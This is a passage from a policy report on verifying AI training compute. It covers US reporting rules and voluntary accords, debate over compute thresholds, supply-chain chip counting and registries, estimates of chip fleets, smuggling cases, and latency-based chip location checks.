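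It is also uncertain how long the state laws will last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers who analysed the order, expect it to face legal hurdles too.

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

For about fifteen months from October 2023, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies in the United States to report both large training runs and large computing clusters. A company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Separately, a company that owned a cluster with a theoretical peak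 of 10^20 operations per second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The cluster rule applied only to machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The 100,000-chip cluster, at 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, would have been exactly large enough for the capacity trigger.

| Hardware | Peak FLOP per second | Capacity trigger | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
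|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 32,000 chips | 3.2 × 10^19 | No | 90 days |
| One site, 100,000 chips | 10^20 | Yes, just | 29 days |
| Twenty sites, 5,000 chips each | 5 × 10^18 per site | No | 29 days, with fast enough links |

A company could therefore have done a training run that met the first trigger on hardware that did not meet the second. It would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no separate cluster report to check the company's figures against. The capacity trigger was also ambiguous, because the order didn't specify a number format. About 50,500 H100s would have reached it at their peak rate for 8-bit numbers, compared with about 101,000 at the 16-bit rate.

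The capacity trigger was much easier to audit, though, because it applied whatever the chips were doing. Anyone who could count the chips could tell whether their owner had to report. The government depended on a company's own calculation to tell whether it had reached 10^26 operations.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes his administration calling the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills from 2026 that would bring back some mandatory reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require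 reports on internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research. Both bills would cover models that a company never releases, which European law largely misses. But a company that hid a run could also leave it out of these reports.

### Voluntary access

For now, the federal government relies on companies' consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Aruba Today, *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*). In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, 2026, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*). These tests can measure what a finished model can do, but they reveal little about the cluster that produced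 it. The government has also reportedly kept its AI rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), so an outside auditor can't test a company's claim to comply with it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check this monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this work. The external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western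 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because this is a claim about safeguards, a company could pass such an audit without disclosing any of the chip-hours it used.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. The White House statement, summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gives the companies until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire the external auditor. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies also stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier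 Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework has a similar weakness. Its most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that it doesn't state, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the accord, the company also hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance services. Trump told reporters at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no possible members (The Standard, 2026). The EU has gone further by having the Commission appoint the experts who evaluate a model on its behalf and requiring it to consider any contracts between them and AI providers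 over at least the previous twelve months.

Evaluators who work inside a company might learn more than visiting auditors. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Someone who spends months at a company may notice a large job that nobody mentioned to the auditors. But this depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. An evaluator who works with the safety team and can't see the scheduler knows little more about chip-hours than an outsider.

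Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that help compare these arrangements. The accord's audits, as its text describes them, would probably provide limited assurance, or moderate assurance if the auditor gets broad access to internal records and can check the company's statements against them. Even an embedded evaluator who saw every job on one cluster couldn't provide high assurance about undisclosed runs, because the company might have another cluster. A published audit should state its assurance level, since readers could otherwise mistake a limited check of safeguards for proof that the company has hidden nothing.

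### The case against compute thresholds

The European and Californian rules both use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The main objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability and risk. Training compute probably fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, for example. Better training methods reduce the compute a given capability requires. If they halved it every year, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, well below the European threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. The same amount of compute is more dangerous in some fields than in others, as the much lower limit for biological models in the 2023 order implied.

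The compute total is also hard to establish. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, examines cumulative compute as a proxy for capability and discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs and the need for standard methods. Two honest developers could do the same work and report different totals, and near the threshold the difference could decide whether the extra duties apply.

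Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold selects which models to examine and doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A developer has to plan its compute before a run starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A regulator who waited for test results would also have to know which of many thousands of models to test. European law follows this reasoning. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

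This answer is good where harmless models exceed the threshold, because the only harm is an unnecessary examination. It is less convincing where dangerous models stay below the threshold, since the Commission can designate only models it knows about. A regulator can lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this makes the audit harder. For OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP means the operator must account for about 99.8% of a quarter's chip-hours instead of about 98%. An inventory that missed about 3,200 of the fleet's 1.7 million chips would then leave enough chips uncounted for a hidden run.

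## Counting the chips from factory to first owner

To get an inventory that accurate, an auditor has to start before the chips reach the operator, because an operator can leave chips off its own list and nobody could tell from the list alone. Several companies handle an AI chip on its way to a data centre, and each keeps records for its own business. To hide a batch of chips, an operator would need consistent false figures in several companies' books.

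### From design to data centre

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What an auditor can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Orders for wafers, by chip model | The designer or its partner | Wafers the factory started |
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers started, working dies produced | The factory | The designer's orders, dies received for packaging |
| Memory | Memory shipped to each customer | The memory makers | Chips packaged × memory per chip |
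| Packaging | Finished chips and rejects | The packaging plant | Dies and memory received |
| Server assembly | Chips fitted in each server | The assembler | Chips the designer delivered |
| Shipment | Customs declarations, delivery notes | Exporter, importer, customs offices | The declaration at the other end |
| Installation | List of equipment at the site | The owner or site operator | Deliveries, the site's power supply |

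Designers such as Nvidia order their chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which builds many copies of a circuit, called dies, on each disc of silicon, or wafer. A count of all wafers is a poor check on the number of AI chips, because the same advanced factories also make chips for phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. An auditor therefore needs TSMC's figures for each product.

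Memory is a better check. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in quantity, almost exclusively for AI, and the four designers took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Each chip model needs a fixed amount, which for Nvidia's B300 is 288 gigabytes. Suppose Nvidia reports a million B300s, which need 288 million gigabytes, but the memory makers delivered 320 million for that model. The extra 32 million gigabytes would be enough for about 111,000 more chips. That memory may instead be in a warehouse or in chips that failed in packaging, so the auditor has to count stock and rejects before drawing a conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes the same kind of comparison to check Epoch's estimates of chip sales.

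Packaging joins the dies and the memory into a finished chip. TSMC also packages the leading AI chips, using a process called CoWoS, and the four designers take 80–85% of CoWoS capacity. An auditor with access to the books of TSMC and the three memory makers could count nearly all the AI chips these designers produce.

After packaging, the chips spread across more companies. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build many of the servers, and Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be one of these firms. Its sales ledger can therefore list a server assembler instead of the owner the auditor needs to identify.

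Customs records are less precise because they group AI chips with other products. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the customs code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips. Countries imported $304 billion of goods under that code in 2023, while Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was about $39 billion over roughly the same period. Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records can still be useful. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records that is consistent with smuggling.

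### A registry of chips

Shavit proposes a chip registry, a single list that links every AI chip to its owner. He thinks a consortium of governments would have to run it, because no single auditor can watch the whole supply chain.

The consortium would start counting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the manufacturing generations needed for efficient training chips. Inspectors could watch the key machines by continuous video and find new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment, which prints the circuits. A chain of custody would then cover the wafers and dies, with each company accounting for what it received and passed on. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its unique identifier under the owner's name. The owner would report any later resale or damage, and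 inspectors would check a sample of the records.

If chips go missing, the last holder is responsible. Suppose a carrier signs for 1,000 dies and the packaging plant receives 990. The carrier is responsible for the missing ten, and the auditor doesn't have to prove who took them. Every company then has a reason to count what it receives before signing. The rule works less well when the last holder is willing to take the blame, as a state-owned company might be. The auditor then learns how many chips are missing but not where they went, and has to assume that someone is using them.

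The identifier also has to stay with the chip. Someone could move a printed label to another chip, so Shavit wants an unalterable identifier burned into the hardware.

Shavit expected packaging to be harder to watch than fabrication, because more companies did it. For today's leading chips, this is less of a problem because TSMC does both. The harder part now is tracking chips from the packaging plant through the assemblers to the owner.

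The registry is still only a design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The paper gives analysis of trade data its highest rating, "currently deployable".

### Tracking chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking the chips themselves, even though an auditor could instead look for data centres, which are large and stay in one place.

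Small sites are hard to detect. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres already had capacities above 10 megawatts in 2023, so a state could put such a cluster inside one of them without building anything new. Hiding one also gets easier over time. Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, so after three years a new cluster with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

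This is convincing for a single site but less so for a whole run. An operator that spreads 100,000 chips over twenty hidden sites gives auditors twenty chances to find one. If auditors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would find at least one 88% of the time. At 2% per site, they would still find at least one 33% of the time. The sites would also share staff, suppliers and network links, so the first discovery could lead to others.

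Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what the rules regulate. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power in 2024 was used for work other than AI. Inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data centre would mostly see sites without AI chips, and some of those sites run classified government networks. The percentage is probably lower now. AI hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its consumption at "tens of gigawatts" by July. But inspecting every medium-sized data centre would still involve wasted and unwelcome visits.

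Knowing who owns a chip still doesn't show whether it was used in a training run. A registry also needs a definition of an AI chip. The United States has already had to revise the one in its export controls, and a registry of data-centre chips would omit gaming chips even if developers learned to pool them for large runs.

The third argument is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch. Epoch's figures on memory and packaging support this. However, a narrow supply chain helps only with chips that have not yet left the factory, and it may not stay narrow. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. By then, the supply chain may be less concentrated. A registry that needs only identifiers and signed receipts could start much sooner. It would still depend on companies in Taiwan, South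 Korea and the United States, and China would have reason to doubt a count of American chips reported only by American companies and their suppliers.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres. They think monitoring data centres may be enough for a regulator overseeing companies in its own country, but put more weight on monitoring chips between rival states. The two methods also complement each other, since inspectors can use a registry to find out how many chips to expect and a visit to check whether the chips are there.

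### How many chips there are

Without a registry, the best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate for 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take a quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running by then. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total sold has grown at the same pace, it will be around 50 million by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

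Most of these figures come from dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) splits this revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the result could be checked because Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million of these chips for $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 each. The paper's own estimate of Hopper revenue was higher, about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. A plausible change in the price therefore moves the count by 800,000, even for the best-documented chip.

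Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals, most of which span a factor of about two. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia chips and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

Chip ownership also has to be estimated. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides this revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment.

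| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI estimates that, with their other chips included, these five companies owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, when they held about 14 million H100 equivalents. Google buys less from Nvidia than Microsoft or Meta does, but its TPUs give it the largest fleet. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents.

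The evidence for a single company can be much worse. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips, but it never confirmed whether it did. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 that year. The difference of 116,000 chips is more than three times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### Reconciling one fleet

Amazon's Trainium2 chips show how much an outsider can learn from public evidence. Amazon designs the chip in-house, and Anthropic is its main user. Two large sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Canton, Mississippi, hold much of the fleet. The figures are for the end of 2025.

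| Evidence | Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|
| Made for Amazon, central estimate | 2.5 million (2–3 million) |
| Made for Amazon, judging by packaging capacity | 1.6–1.9 million |
| At New Carlisle | 1.0 million |
| At Canton | 0.3 million |
| Elsewhere | 0.3–1.7 million |

The count of installed chips comes from satellite images and Amazon's statements. Some of the million chips at New Carlisle may not have been installed yet. The central production estimate, by You and colleagues, assumes that the two sites hold about half of the fleet. One reason for this assumption is that Amazon's revenue from Trainium2 rentals rose 150% in the quarter after the sites started up. If all of that growth came from the two sites, they brought in 60% of that quarter's rental revenue.

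The figure based on packaging is a separate check. Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to predict that 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced in 2025. Adding about 500,000 from 2024 gives 1.6–1.9 million. You et al. think the prediction was too low, but they use it as evidence that the true number isn't far higher than their own estimate.

New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. A Trainium2 is about two thirds as powerful as an H100, so a million of them would equal about 670,000 H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. With a million chips, the site would have 1,100 watts of capacity per chip. Since a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, that would be enough for chips rated at about 550 watts. An auditor would compare this with the rating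 on the data sheet. If the rating were 500 watts, the site could power 1.1 million chips, and the power supply alone would not rule out 100,000 undeclared ones.

So the installed chips, their computing power and the electricity supply are roughly consistent, although the estimates may rest partly on the same satellite images and company statements. The chips elsewhere are the larger problem. Amazon has ordinary uses for them, such as Alexa and its service for renting out AI models, and Anthropic also uses Trainium chips at other sites. But the range of 0.3–1.7 million is far too wide for an audit, because about 48,000 Trainium2 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An auditor would need the suppliers' invoices and Amazon's equipment list to narrow it.

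### What the count misses

A registry started today would not include the chips companies have already bought. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up 40% of the world's stock after one year and 6% after three. Their number matters more to an auditor than their share, because one per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Shavit accepts that unregistered chips limit how small a run his system could reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest reducing the gap by having owners declare their existing chips and let inspectors count them.

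Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to estimate from outside. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue. You et al. estimate that a TPU v7 costs $12,000, while one research firm puts the price at $8,000. A billion dollars would buy about 83,000 chips at the higher price and 125,000 at the lower. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, though it thinks there are far fewer of them. A registry would remove much of this uncertainty because it would count chips at the factory, whether or not anyone sold them.

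Chinese production is the most serious gap in the chip count for a treaty. Estimates of Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 range from 200,000 chips, by the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. You et al. settle on about 800,000, equivalent in computing power to 530,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

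Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by Epoch AI's estimate, but it is still large enough to matter to an auditor, since chips equal to 530,000 H100s could do sixteen runs of 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. Foreign memory makers' records offer one outside check on that output because Huawei has relied on imported memory, but Chinese companies may also have stockpiles of it. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million memory stacks in December 2024, before new US export controls cut off most of the trade.

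Epoch AI's ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips and the unsold stock of Nvidia and other suppliers, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. But the figures can also include too many chips, because Epoch does not subtract those that owners have retired.

### What governments could do with the count

Governments already have some use for such figures. US policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 to China requires evidence that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Epoch's component data help to test this by showing how many wafers and how much memory and packaging a given number of chips requires.

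A government could start an audit with the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute, since their records would cover most of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes. To audit them, the government would also have to ask their cloud providers which customers used which chips.

The count also helps a government decide how many inspectors to hire. If 16 million H100 equivalents are in operation, at most 160 sites can have 100,000 or more, and at most 3,200 can have 5,000 or more. Suppose a team of four can inspect 40 sites a year. Sixteen inspectors could then visit every site with at least 100,000 annually, but lowering the threshold to 5,000 could require as many as 320 inspectors.

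A registry would also let a government notice missing chips. Suppose a company starts a quarter with 400,000 registered chips, receives 60,000 and reports that it has sold or scrapped 5,000. It should have 455,000. If inspectors find only 450,000, the other 5,000 may be in a repair shop or listed under the wrong site. The company should still have to show where they are, because 5,000 H100s in a hidden cluster could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, which is above the European threshold.

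## Following chips after sale through resale, relocation and rental

A company's chip list becomes less accurate after delivery, even if it was correct on the day. Owners sell older chips, move servers between buildings and send broken ones for repair. Suppose 3.5% of a fleet of 400,000 chips changes owner, site or condition each quarter, and the owner reports nine out of ten changes. After a year, about 5,600 entries are wrong. Most of the errors will be harmless, but 5,600 H100s are enough for a hidden run above the European threshold, so the auditor can't ignore them.

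Owners also rent chips to other companies. The list then stays correct, but it names a company that isn't using the chips.

### Diverted chips

Diversion means chips reach a buyer or country other than the declared one. Most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia chips that reached China despite the export controls the United States introduced in 2022. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

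Public figures mostly give the value of the chips rather than their number, but two prices per chip can be used to estimate a rough range for the number. Nvidia's average price for its Hopper chips was $25,000. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) describes a Taiwanese case in which prosecutors charged several people over 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. If each server held eight chips, that is about $68,000 per chip, including a share of the server.

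| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to China over three months (Financial Times, cited by Transformer) | $1 billion | 15,000–40,000 |
| Super Micro employees, US charges | $510 million | 7,500–20,000 |
| Texas smuggling ring, 2025 | $160 million | 2,400–6,400 |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | $40 million | 600 |

The first figure comes from a newspaper investigation and the others from allegations by the authorities. If smugglers kept up the rate in the first row, they would move 60,000 to 160,000 chips a year, less than 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has called the diversion that authorities and the media have found "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But a few months of smuggling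 at that rate could supply the 32,000 H100s that can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if most of the chips ended up with the same buyer.

C4ADS, a non-profit that traces illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along the regional routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That figure includes only what investigators found, and authorities believe the real trade is worth billions.

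Serial numbers and delivery records matter most in these cases because they connect a server in a rack to a sale. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers sent Nvidia-powered servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, removed labels and serial numbers, and showed American inspectors dummy servers. An inspector who only counted servers would have found the expected number. When servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reported in Shanghai, their maker, Gigabyte, could still connect them to a sale. The company said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A shipping record can't prevent diversion, but investigators can use it to identify which buyer to question.

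The case of the Singaporean company Megaspeed shows how hard it is for even a chip's designer to keep count of its chips after sale. C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and US authorities are investigating it for suspected smuggling, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed. In December 2026, he told the Senate that Nvidia had suspended shipments to Megaspeed after Nvidia could not open certain boxes at one site, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. The two statements may refer to different visits, but an auditor has to treat the contents of unopened boxes as uncounted.

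Megaspeed's chips may also have had to move. In April 2026, the company's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract for 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 57,000 H100s by Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts per 5,000 chips. If Megaspeed had filled the space, an auditor using a list of addresses from March would have looked for those chips in the wrong building by May.

### Checks on exported chips

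*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for IAPS, compares checks that the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at the site that day | Takes a lot of staff and money |
| Video inspection | The same, at lower cost | The operator can stage or fake the video |
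| Response delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Doesn't cover shipping and storage |
| Know-your-customer check | Who the buyer is and who owns it | Describes the buyer only at the time of sale |
| Comparison of declared use with public records | Whether the use fits the buyer's business | A suitable business can still misuse the chips |

Avellar suggests combining the delay check with video inspections and visits. The delay check is cheap enough to run all the time, and an odd result can trigger one of the other two. The checks are useful even if they can be evaded, as long as they make smuggling more expensive.

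The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar expects the administration's $450 million request for 2027 to leave a gap even if Congress grants it. Nvidia inspects customers' sites itself, but GZERO Media reports that it and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Avellar proposes independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

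### Locating a chip by response delay

The delay check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A landmark server, whose location the auditor knows, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the time for the round trip. Since the signal travels both ways, the limit is

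maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Malaysia could take 40 milliseconds to answer because of a poor connection. An operator can also delay a reply deliberately, but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply can still confirm that a chip is near a server.

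The precision depends on where the servers are. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers about 3 million square kilometres. A circle of that size centred on Singapore contains no part of mainland China, but one centred on Hanoi includes Guangzhou. An auditor can narrow the area by using several servers, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. To place the chip within 100 kilometres, a single server would have to receive a reply within a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for network delays or for the chip to respond. The method is better at identifying a country or region than a building.

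A location check also can't show who is using the chip or for what. It relies on the chip's identity key staying secret, since anyone who copied the key could answer from a different place. It works only while the chip is connected, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage, on an isolated network or in a smuggler's warehouse. If 1% of a fleet of 400,000 chips is offline on a given day, the auditor must account for 4,000 chips. A workable rule would give each chip a deadline for its next reply and require the owner to show the auditor any chip that misses it.

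Grunewald says developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia has developed a similar feature that measures delays to its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It has also released Fleet Intelligence, software that data centres use to monitor their chips and track where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use this software. The software was then running on just over 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock.

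An auditor could not rely on Fleet Intelligence alone. According to a report cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, the tool doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Converge Digest reports that it can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not of older Hopper chips, so the H100s and H200s that make up much of the existing stock can appear in its inventory without that proof.

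### Tracking bills and the case against them

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report problems such as disabled tracking. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

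The law's wording will determine how much it helps an auditor. According to Eastland, the law is set to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Infobae reports that site inspections, sworn company statements or signals from the chips would qualify. A signal gives the auditor a measurement that the owner can't easily falsify, whereas a sworn statement is another declaration by the owner, although lying in it may be a crime.

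Two related bills would help in other ways. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Their tips could reveal chips that never connect to a network.

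Chipmakers object that tracking may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) refused to support requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors in the House, replies that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, but Nvidia never put this in writing and has not confirmed it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking can work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* also cites a report that Google's parent company uses a similar system to locate its own TPUs. Tracking is clearly feasible when the chips' owner cooperates, but it is much less certain to work when the owner wants to hide them.

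A second objection is that tracking could give a foreign government a back door into a data centre. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about this. Nvidia denies it, and security specialists quoted by TRT World say that developers can build location checks without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. Nvidia has published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, which can't switch chips off. Outsiders can inspect that code more easily than the chip's internal circuits. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Critics therefore have some reason to see tracking as a first step towards remote control.

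The civil-liberties concern is that a government able to track chips could also watch the people who use them. Locating a data-centre chip to within a few hundred kilometres reveals very little about any person. Customer records are more sensitive because they can show who was working on an unannounced product and how much computation it needed. An auditor can reduce the intrusion by first asking for each customer's total chip-hours, then requesting names and contracts only for large users.

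### Rented chips

When a company rents compute, up to four parties hold parts of the evidence.

| Party | What its records show | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord of the building | The tenant and its power consumption | Who uses the chips |
| Cloud provider that owns the chips | Serial numbers, customers, chip-hours sold | The customers' own clients |
| Reseller | Its clients and the capacity they bought | The location of the chips |
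| User | Code, data and jobs | Work by the chips' other users |

Landlords used to have little reason to ask what was inside a tenant's servers. A legal advisory published by Mondaq (2026) warns that they may now be liable under US export law if restricted chips or users are present, even through a subtenant. It advises them to find out which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purposes.

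Cloud providers identify users through know-your-customer checks, as banks do. The provider collects the customer's registration documents, identifies its direct and ultimate owners, and compares the names with lists of restricted parties. It can also check whether the order fits the business. For example, a trading company with five employees should have to explain an order for 4,000 H100s. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners, but points out that such a check can't serve as ongoing monitoring. If the customer changes hands or resells its capacity a month later, the provider's file is out of date.

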